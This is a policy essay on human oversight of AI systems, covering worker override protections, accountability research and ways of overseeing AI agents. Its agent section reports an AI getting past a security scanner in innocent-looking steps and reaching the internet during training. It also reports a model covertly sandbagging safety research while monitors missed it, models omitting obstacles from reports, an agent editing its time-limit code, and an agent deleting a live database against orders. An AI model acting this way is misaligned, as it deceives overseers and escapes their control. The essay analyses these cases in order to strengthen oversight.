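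The bill also covers people who make coverage decisions for health insurers. If the allegations about naviHealth's 1 per cent target are right, its staff are the kind of employees who need this protection. Under the bill, each employer would have to set up a committee on its AI systems, with at least as many ordinary staff as managers, to review how its policies worked and recommend improvements.

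One clause forbids employers to share data on how often an identifiable professional overrides the AI's advice. This would make it harder for managers to pressure people with high override rates. It might also hinder useful feedback, because a hospital needs data on individuals to tell a nurse which of her overrides were mistakes. The bill doesn't say whether "sharing" includes letting a supervisor see the data, so a regulator would have to decide how much feedback to allow.

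Congress has not voted on the bill. As of late August 2026, LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025) listed no action after the day the bill was introduced.

California's legislature did pass a similar bill. The bill, as described in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have barred employers from retaliating against workers in direct patient care "based solely on" their overriding an AI system or relying on it. That would have protected a nurse who followed a bad recommendation as well as one who rejected it. Workers would still have had to meet professional standards and follow their employer's written procedures, except any that barred them from ever overriding the system.

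Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he objected that the "solely" test was impractical and that the state's Labor Commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The second objection has some force. A hospital would often have said that it disciplined a nurse for poor care and not for overriding the AI. The commissioner could hardly have decided which was true without forming some view of her care, even though the bill did not require a ruling on it. Legislators could meet the objection by having the commissioner consult the nursing or medical board.

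The word "solely" was also a weakness from the nurses' point of view, since an employer can usually find a second reason.

On the same day the governor signed AB 1979, which from January 2027 requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals exercise independent judgement when AI informs care. A violation counts as unprofessional conduct. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, points out that the state has strengthened the requirement that clinicians use their own judgement without enacting the proposed protections for those whose judgement differs from the algorithm's. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that the governor signed seven of the nine AI bills unions had pushed for, and that the two he vetoed would have protected health workers.

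A third bill, SB 1011, dealt with electricity and gas companies. An earlier draft went further than any of the other measures. It required reviewers to have enough time and information to assess an AI system's output, and the authority to reject it "without adverse consequence to the reviewer". It also ruled out performance targets that made rejection "functionally impractical". These provisions covered most of the working conditions that good oversight depends on. Based on the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), amendments in May 2026 appear to have removed them and left the state's utilities commission to write requirements for high-risk uses.

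Ten days later the bill's author, Senator McNerney, had it moved to the inactive file. It was still there at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026), and it lapsed with the legislative session. A committee also held back an earlier bill on human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure in August, according to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025).

### What a union contract can add

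A union contract can protect staff who object, even without new legislation. Many American union contracts allow discipline only for "just cause", so a nurse who overrides an alert in good faith can make her employer justify a reprimand to an independent arbitrator. Most other American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid.

Some contracts now deal with AI directly. Journalists at the American news organisation Politico negotiated a clause that requires 60 days' notice of certain AI tools, and human oversight when the company uses AI in newsgathering. Politico then published AI-generated live summaries of political events and offered subscribers a tool that wrote reports from its journalism. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract. The journalists only had to show that the company had promised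 human oversight and not provided it, without proving that it had retaliated against anyone or broken a statute.

Nurses' unions in California use an older tool, the *assignment despite objection* form. A nurse who believes that her assignment is unsafe tells her supervisor and records the objection, but usually carries on with the work. The form doesn't free her from her professional duties, but it makes it hard for the hospital to claim later that nobody told it. Such a record would also have been useful to staff in Australia. A benefits officer could use a similar form when she receives ninety flags and has time for only thirty.

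Only about 6 per cent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, compared with about a third of government employees. American benefits officers, who work for the government, are therefore more likely to have such a contract than bankers who explain a computer's loan refusals or reviewers at a health insurer.

### The person nearest the machine

Staff can also suffer for failing to object. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied the nurses behind Sepsis Watch, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator similarly absorbs moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

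One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was shut. The light showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had drawn a natural conclusion from a misleading display.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had been looking at a phone and deserved some of the blame. But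 Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a machine that almost never failed, and people do that badly.

Experiments suggest that ordinary people tend to assign blame this way. In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, participants judged imaginary crashes in cars that a human and a machine drove together. When both had made a mistake, participants blamed the human more than the machine. But blame can also reach senior people. After Robodebt, which had left frontline staff with little say in individual debts, the authorities referred 16 public servants for investigation, and the Royal Commission directed much of its criticism at ministers and senior officials.

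The second half of AB 2575 was meant to prevent a moral crumple zone in court. Suppose a hospital's AI system wrongly rates a patient as low-risk, a nurse does not override it, and the patient is harmed and sues the company that made the system. California law already bars the company from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the company can try to argue that the nurse's failure to override was a *superseding cause*, meaning a later event so important that it frees the company from liability altogether. The bill would have ruled out that defence. National Nurses United (2026), a nurses' union that supported the bill, said this would keep companies from scapegoating health workers.

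The company could still have asked the jury to divide the blame. A finding that the nurse was 30 per cent at fault, for example, could have reduced what the company owed, but not to nothing. Patients could also still have sued nurses for malpractice. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a nurse who ignores a computer's obvious error should bear some responsibility for it. According to Nonalgorithmic, the governor's veto message did not discuss this part of the bill, so it is unclear whether he objected to it.

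### Does the threat of blame make people check?

Holding overseers personally responsible may make them pay more attention. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, students performed a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both omission and commission. So accountability can reduce automation bias, at least in a short laboratory task.

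The benefit depends on what people have to answer for. Other participants in the experiment expected to explain something narrower, such as how fast they responded, and that did not help in the same way. An agency that holds its officers accountable for the number of cases they clear should therefore not expect them to catch more wrong flags.

The effect may also be weaker among professionals. In an earlier study of airline pilots by the same group, telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no detectable difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

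In a 1999 review of the wider research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and how people reached the decision, not only the outcome. People tend to say what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is. If they learn only afterwards that they must justify a decision, they tend to defend what they have already done.

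Personal liability meets few of these conditions. A lawsuit or disciplinary hearing takes place after something has gone wrong, when everyone knows the outcome. If an officer's managers have just bought the system, she can also guess what they want to hear.

Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where serving soldiers could not sue over negligent treatment but their relatives could. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. This implies that the threat of being sued made doctors do more without measurably improving patients' health.

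The threat of a lawsuit may discourage doctors from disagreeing with an AI system. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, they were not similarly lenient towards a doctor who rejected the advice. A doctor who thinks only about lawsuits therefore has a reason to accept a recommendation of standard treatment, even when it doesn't suit the patient.

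The benefits officer's incentives may be more lopsided still. Suppose she gets the same reprimand for releasing a fraudulent payment as for stopping an honest one. The agency always discovers the first mistake, but it learns of the second only when the claimant appeals, which one in ten does. If *p* is the probability that the claim is fraudulent, releasing the payment is safer for her only if

p < 0.1 × (1 − p)

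This means that an officer who fears a reprimand releases a payment only when p, the chance of fraud, is below about 9 per cent. An officer who only wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would release it whenever p was below 50 per cent. At a 30 per cent chance of fraud, the officer who fears a reprimand stops a payment that is probably honest. A harsher penalty for both mistakes would not change this, because the difference in how often the agency discovers them distorts her choice. Checking a random sample of the payments she stopped would reduce that difference.

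None of these studies measured paperwork, so they don't show whether people who fear blame write longer notes instead of making better checks. This is plausible, because officers can produce their notes at a disciplinary hearing, and data protection regulators already want a record of what each reviewer did. An agency could test it by telling a random half of its officers that an experienced colleague will ask them to explain a few of their decisions each month. It could then compare how many wrong flags each half catches, how many correct flags each half rejects, and how long their notes are.

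## Can staff oversee AI agents that act faster than people can read?

So far the benefits officer has had one score to consider for each claim. An *AI agent* gives her far more to check because it carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as databases and email, with little direction. Suppose an agent takes 5,000 steps overnight to work through 300 claims. It opens files, fetches bank records, compares addresses, drafts letters and puts some payments on hold.

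Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that someone who gives an agent a goal hands over discretion as well as labour, because the agent chooses how to pursue the goal. It may misread the goal, plan badly or carry out a good plan wrongly. Small risks also add up. If each step has a chance *q* of doing serious harm, the chance that a run of *n* steps does so at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^n

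With q at one in 1,000, a run of 200 steps has an 18 per cent chance of doing serious harm.

A person can oversee an AI agent by approving each step, reviewing the finished work, responding to alerts or setting limits in advance. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through one AI company's public interface. Programmers can test an agent's work and usually undo it, so oversight may be harder in other fields.

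### Approving each step

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for the user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. That made the user a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. The user had to understand a technical command and predict its effect, sometimes hundreds of times a day.

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's approval requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate could be appropriate if nearly all the commands are harmless, so the company commissioned a test. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the command in one approval request with a clearly dangerous one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the dangerous command appeared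 early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers caught only 6 that the check had missed, so adding a person would have raised the total to 943. In the 200-step example, catching 13.6 per cent of harmful steps would reduce the risk from 18 to 16 per cent, and catching 89 per cent would reduce it to about 2 per cent.

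Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. As in many laboratory studies, the testers had nothing of their own at stake. The company also did not publish the share of harmless commands that the check blocked, which is *f* in the break-even formula. It separately examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions in which users approved steps by hand, and in 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

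The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that the check still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of the company's claims. He gives the example of a routine-looking instruction to download some files with a small program that secretly sends the user's data to an attacker. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do damage.

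In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team customers. The user's role has thus changed from approving actions to switching the system on or off. Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that new users let an AI agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of the agent's turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary.

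That is plausible, but an interruption isn't always oversight. People interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction about a third of the time, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much 17 per cent of the time. They were also less involved in harder work, playing some part in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Claude itself classified these data, and Anthropic could not see reviews outside its own systems.

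Staff who approve steps one at a time also miss harm that comes from the sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures found when the company's staff used a model built for long tasks. In one, the model got round a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. Similarly, an AI agent handling benefits could have permission to read bank records, note a missing statement and hold a payment. Together, those steps could cut off someone whose bank was late sending the statement.

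### Reviewing the finished work

Programmers usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can examine before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year.

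Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
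| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Given the growth in volume, these figures imply that about four times as many changes went through without a written comment from any human reviewer.

He and colleagues compared code changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Changes labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review, and they took about 20 per cent longer to go from that review to approval. Reviewers were therefore not simply approving AI-written code, and the main problem seems to be the amount of it they have to review.

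*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of public code for AI research, found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no trace of AI. The review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with such a trace, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor appropriate weight. Among people who ran whole fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30 per cent. This group therefore already worked with less review than others before using the agents.

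Some reviewers have adapted by using AI to decide what to read. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 per cent of surveyed developers used AI to understand a proposed change or guide their review, and 25 per cent used it to choose which parts deserved attention. This saves time, but reviewers may overlook whatever the AI leaves out.

Staff who read only an agent's result can miss a bad method. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined the averages. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly was close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined the agent's steps. An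 AI agent that handles benefits claims could likewise decide one claim correctly using a method that will fail on later claims.

Examining an AI agent's steps takes time. In a test cited by Passi and Singh, five agents working together to find which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart exchanged 90 messages and produced a log of 7,230 words. Asking for an explanation is quicker but less reliable, because AI systems can give plausible accounts of their work that are incomplete or wrong. In its safety report on the GPT-6.2 models, quoted by the newsletter thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that the models were more likely than their predecessor to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

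### Do reversions measure the quality of review?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review shrank while the share of pull requests that *reverted* a change (undid it after it had gone into the product) fell slightly. This could mean that the lost review had not been catching many problems.

The figure can't support that conclusion by itself. Somebody has to notice a fault before anyone reverts the change, and people may notice fewer faults when fewer of them read the code. Programmers also often fix a fault with another change instead of reverting the first. Some faults, such as code that is needlessly hard to maintain, may cause no trouble for years. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting reversions misses defects, service failures and maintenance problems.

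In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug in the same codebase than to add a new feature. But the number of bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It doesn't show whether the AI reviewers were catching the faults people used to catch, whether the new code had fewer faults, or whether faults were building up unnoticed. To find out, the company could ask experienced engineers to closely examine a random sample of the changes that passed without comment. A benefits agency that judged its agent by successful appeals would face the same problem.

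### Acting on an alert

A monitoring system can check every step the agent takes and alert a person only when something looks wrong. That person needs to be available, understand the alert quickly and have the authority to stop the agent.

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline found a route to a public chatbot during training. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds would complete 900 steps in that time. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added further precautions.

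Automated monitors also miss things that people notice. OpenAI's report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, an AI model, did worse work on some safety research without admitting it. According to a passage quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI's researchers first saw the model add needless preliminary steps, abandon solutions that worked and report obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

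Inc. Russia reported that the first complaints came in late August, and Transformer reported that an OpenAI researcher who works on monitoring publicly raised the same worry in September. The company then built tests that confirmed and measured the problem. Staff probably noticed because they knew the work well enough to recognise a false obstacle. A benefits officer who has never processed a claim herself would be less likely to spot one. We cannot tell from this episode how many similar failures both the staff and the monitors missed.

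### Setting limits in advance

The user can also restrict an agent before it starts, which Passi and Singh call *steering*. She can limit which files it can open, cap its spending or require approval for certain actions. She can also tell it how to do the task.

To steer an agent, an employee has to foresee what might go wrong. The biologists argued over how much method to put in their instructions. If they included too little, the agent filled the gaps with its own assumptions, but if they included too much, they had already done the difficult thinking and a success would reveal little about the agent. For most employees the problem would be more practical, because writing out every exception can take longer than doing the task.

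An instruction also depends more on an agent's compliance than a barrier does. Sakana AI put a time limit on experiments run by its "AI Scientist" agent. When some experiments took too long, the agent tried to change the code that set the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An officer who only instructs a benefits agent not to stop payments relies on it to comply. Its compliance matters much less if her agency withholds access to the payment system.

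Companies have tightened limits on AI agents after failures. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and offer a mode in which the agent could only plan. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that one of Amazon's cloud services had been interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let an AI agent make changes. Amazon blamed badly configured access permissions, not the AI, but said it had begun requiring a colleague to review access to live systems.

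OpenAI paused its long-running model after the failures its staff encountered. Before restoring limited access, it added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more ability to see and control the model's work. None of these accounts shows how well the new rules worked. Still, Amazon's response suggests that requiring human approval can make sense at the few points where an agent could do great damage, even if requiring it for every command fails.

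### Can the planning stage count as human oversight?

Passi and Singh think oversight needs four things: knowledge of the system, the ability to see what it does, control over it and the chance to intervene in time. In their view, builders have concentrated on intervention, for instance by adding a pause button, without giving people enough information to know when to press it.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, offer a way to reduce the dependence on intervention. They agree that nobody can approve every action without defeating the purpose of an agent. They propose that a person do much of the overseeing beforehand, by writing what they call a *normative agenda*. It has four kinds of content, which for the benefits agent might look like this:

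- purposes, such as finding incorrect payments without delaying correct ones
- boundaries, such as a ban on using nationality
- considerations for cases that the rules don't settle, such as the harm of leaving a family without rent
- triggers for calling a person, such as any sign that the claimant has fled violence

The agent works within the agenda, and afterwards the overseer reads what it did and revises the agenda. The paper's main example is an agent that manages a professor's diary. It declines each meeting for a good reason, and the professor would not have objected to any single refusal, but over a week it turns away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice. When she looks at the whole week, she realises that she never told the agent how much supervising students mattered to her.

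This partly answers the biologists' dilemma, because the overseer doesn't have to foresee everything at the start. It also requires a suitable system. Baum and colleagues set three conditions and match them to the abilities that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to have.

| Condition | What it means | Ability under Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectability | The overseer can compare the agent's record with the agenda and see patterns | Understand and monitor the system |
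| Articulability | The agenda can contain reasons and exceptions, as well as fixed rules | Interpret the output correctly |
| Modifiability, with external barriers and alarms | Revisions reach the agent reliably and soon enough | Override the output and stop the system |

The first match is convincing, since looking for patterns across many actions is a sensible part of monitoring an agent. The second is looser, because someone can write an excellent agenda and still misread the result. The third is incomplete, because Article 14 refers to a decision not to use the output "in any particular situation", while an alarm set in advance alerts the overseer only to situations that somebody anticipated. She would also need to be able to step in when no alarm has sounded. The scheme has no counterpart to Article 14's remaining item, awareness of automation bias, though an overseer could easily come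 to trust an agent that usually follows her agenda.

Baum and colleagues suggest that writing the agenda could fall under the deployer's duties in Article 26, while the provider would have to build a system that can follow it. They accept that an organisation could produce agendas and inspection records purely for show, and that real inspection needs time that employers must protect. Their account covers one person who directs an agent, and they say it would need further work to cover an institution in that role. This limitation matters for a benefits office, where managers and lawyers would probably write most of the agenda and the officer would have to deal with its results.

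The proposal also makes the officer who writes the agenda answerable for harm even if she did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues mean that she owes an explanation, not that she deserves blame. But Passi and Singh worry that users will become "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they had little control over, and in a disciplinary meeting, having to explain a harm may soon turn into being blamed for it. The officer should therefore answer only for the parts of the agenda that she could change.

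The paper does not support replacing overseers with paperwork. It argues that current agents do not appear to meet the three conditions, and that organisations should defer high-risk uses that depend on these agents until they do. It also argues that whether going ahead anyway would breach Article 14 depends on the case.

### Which judgements stay with staff

At least on Anthropic's figures, people are worst at routinely approving individual steps, which is the part of oversight that automated checks do best. An agency can reasonably automate these approvals if it also reviews samples of both the actions the checks allow and those they block.

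People seem to engage with plans. The Claude Code users who approved 97 per cent of single actions rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. That doesn't prove they rejected the right ones, but a plan is short enough to read, and a person can judge whether it suits the purpose. A benefits officer could notice that the agent intends to treat every missing bank statement as suspicious, and correct the plan before the agent applies it to 300 claims.

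She should also make the decisions that are hard to reverse herself. Anthropic classed only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions as irreversible. At that rate, the overnight run of 5,000 steps would include 40 irreversible actions, and she could spend ten minutes on each in under seven hours. The share would probably be higher in a benefits office, where a later repayment doesn't undo a missed rent payment. If the agent proposes holding more payments than she can examine, the agency should slow the agent down. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

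Her suspicions are still useful too, as those of OpenAI's researchers were, but only if she keeps seeing whole cases. An agency could have her follow a few of the agent's claims from start to finish each week. Passi and Singh also recommend that employers decide in advance who may stop an agent, withdraw its access or order it to redo the work.

The provider and the agency's technical staff, not the officer, decide which systems the agent can reach, whether its logs are readable and how quickly an alarm stops it. The officer and her agency also can't learn much from a failure that has so far happened only elsewhere. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* proposes that organisations report serious failures and near misses to a central database. A regulator could then see, for example, that five agencies had each dismissed the same fault as an isolated case.

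## What should the law fix, and what should it leave to staff?

Lawmakers can require a capable overseer for every risky AI system. They can also require proof that oversight works, a better-designed workplace, checks on the overseer, or more power for staff, or they can do without case-by-case review. An agency could follow several of these proposals at once, but they place the burden of failure on different people.

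### One phrase for very different jobs

A law that requires a "human in the loop" may require very little. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies such arrangements using the *oracle machine*, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person, and a question is "real" only if different answers could lead to different results.

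- In *trivial monitoring*, the program asks no real questions, and the person can only stop it or let it finish.
- In *endpoint action*, it asks one real question at the end, and the answer is the result.
- In *involved interaction*, it asks several, with no limit fixed in advance, and each answer can change what it does next.

A benefits officer who can only halt an overnight run is monitoring. If she decides whether to pay, hold or investigate a claim, that is endpoint action. If she tells the system that a claimant has fled to a refuge, sees a new score and then corrects something else, that is involved interaction. Involved interaction can solve more problems than endpoint action with the same person's help, because mathematically it is a *Turing reduction*, while endpoint action is a *many-one reduction*.

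Chiodo and colleagues therefore see most promise in involved interaction, but it makes responsibility harder to assign because the result comes from many exchanges. The mathematics also doesn't account for human limits. Twenty yes-or-no questions are mathematically equivalent to one choice among 1,048,576 options, which nobody could make.

An inspector may struggle to tell these arrangements apart. A program could keep prompting the officer for answers without using them, and she would still look busy and well consulted, so the inspector would have to find out what her answers change.

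The law can itself cause a failure. Chiodo and colleagues describe the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame, where the alarm system involved no AI. French alarms never call the fire brigade directly, so a person had to confirm the fire first. The employee on duty was on his third day, the alarm did not show exactly where the fire was, and a guard climbed to the wrong attic. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the brigade.

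### A capable overseer for every risky system

There is a good case for the EU AI Act's approach. Legislators can require each organisation to find, train and support a suitable person without having to understand every workplace themselves. That person can correct a mistake before it harms a claimant, and can point to the law when asking for more time or authority.

The approach is untested in practice because the high-risk duties start only in December 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the postponement gave more time but did not fix the Act's excessive demands. In experiments, radiologists and judges with enough experience to meet any sensible test of competence still did badly with AI advice, which gives some reason to doubt the approach. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately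 address design and context as causes of automation bias.

An ineffective overseer can do harm by making people trust an AI system too much. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, the Act relies on oversight partly to encourage people to adopt AI. The legal scholar Johann Laux said in a February 2026 Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people trust a system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. That added trust is misplaced if the human catches few errors. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to environmental claims that companies use to make a product look greener than it is.

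Legislators keep requiring human oversight even though the evidence for it is so mixed. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, an abstract published by the National University of Singapore's law faculty in 2026, Goldenfein argues that they do so because oversight is useful to managers. The law may treat an overseer as a final decision-maker, as the operator of a system or as an input to a supply chain. Each form lets managers organise the work and spread accountability and liability differently. On this view, an oversight duty is a management tool for balancing compliance, efficiency and legal risk.

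The abstract states this thesis without its supporting case studies, but some other evidence is consistent with it. Wilson and colleagues note that a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a person played a role. That gave companies a reason to say a person was involved. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

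Goldenfein's argument is a good reason not to reduce an organisation's liability merely because a person was present. It doesn't prove that overseers are useless to the public, because someone appointed to limit a company's liability may still catch errors.

### Proof before use

Under the AI Act, an agency that uses a high-risk system must assign someone to oversee it. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) would require the agency to justify using the system first. Of the 41 policies Green surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made solely by computer, 14 emphasise staff discretion and 7 require "meaningful" human input. None requires the agency to test beforehand whether people can oversee the system.

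Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, has two stages. The agency first writes a public justification for using the algorithm. If governments should never use an algorithm for that purpose, as Green believes of police facial recognition, the agency does not adopt it. Otherwise, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the system, given the stakes.

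| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **System not trustworthy** | People decide, with AI only where research shows a benefit | People alone decide |
| **System trustworthy** | The system mainly or wholly decides | People decide, with AI only where research shows a benefit |

If people and the system will work together, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests experiments with ordinary volunteers, then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the system is in use. In the second stage of Green's proposal, the public or an elected body must approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule that city departments must get the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

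This would force agencies to say what they want from a system. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, provided it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score has no use unless it changes some decisions.

Testing oversight can take many outputs, though, especially where the system is rarely wrong. To estimate the share of errors that officers catch to within 10 percentage points either way, an agency needs to test them on about 100 errors. If half of its fraud flags are wrong, it needs about 200 flags. With a 3 per cent error rate it would need about 3,300 outputs, and with 0.5 per cent about 20,000. Planting errors would take less work but would probably overstate how many real errors officers catch.

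Green wrote that most evidence was against human oversight, and the later study of bail judges supports him. But laboratory tests might have missed the benefit that Grimon and Mills found in their child-protection trial, because that benefit seems to have come from discussion among experienced colleagues. A law that requires proof should therefore allow small, closely watched trials, or it will prevent agencies from collecting the best proof.

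Somebody also has to judge the evidence. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that the AI Act's reliance on technical standards and conformity assessments could shift regulatory power to private actors. Green's requirement of public approval guards against this, but a city council would need independent advice because it may not be able to tell a good experiment from a bad one.

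### Person and machine as one system

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that lawmakers often make the mistake of adding a person wherever a machine does something badly, because they assume that people do it well. But a person and a machine together can fail in ways that neither would alone. The law should regulate the combination, and should start by stating what the person is for.

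Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles for a person overseeing an AI system, such as correcting errors, taking over in a breakdown, explaining a decision, protecting people's dignity or slowing a process down. Less admirably, the person may be there to take the blame, to keep their job or to reassure a regulator. Each role needs different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains it only needs to understand it. If the DWP had to state a role for the employees who review flagged advances, it would have to say that they judge claims rather than oversee the model.

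American railway regulation shows how detailed such rules can be. Designers of systems that stop trains automatically must allow for operators' limited attention and memory. They must keep operators actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, tell them why the system acted, and use no more than seven colours on the display. Companies also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can compare them with experience. A benefits agency, for example, could record that it expects officers to spend ten minutes on each flag and catch half of the incorrect flags.

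A regulator who looks at the whole system can also see when an employee has conflicting goals. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe opioids. The company that makes it insists that the score doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution, even if she has been trained to spot the algorithm's mistakes.

This proposal fits the workplace evidence better than the others that keep case-by-case review, because time, information and authority affected oversight as much as individual ability did. It would have drawn attention to the airport's decision to run cleaning robots in crowds. Its main weakness is that Crootof and colleagues take their examples from railways, nuclear power and medical devices, where failures kill people and regulators can count them. They doubt that anyone could verify as easily whether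 an overseer protects dignity or fairness. They also accept that such costly regulation may be harder to justify where lives are not at risk.

Critics of the 2021 draft of the AI Act objected that it made nobody responsible for the person and machine together. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring deployers to give overseers training, authority and support. But it still divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer, so each could blame the other for problems caused by a confusing screen in an understaffed office.

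### Checks on the overseer

Laux starts from the possibility that the overseer will fail. He borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building in distrust, through elections, courts and separated powers. For AI, Laux proposes six principles:

- require evidence that overseers are competent
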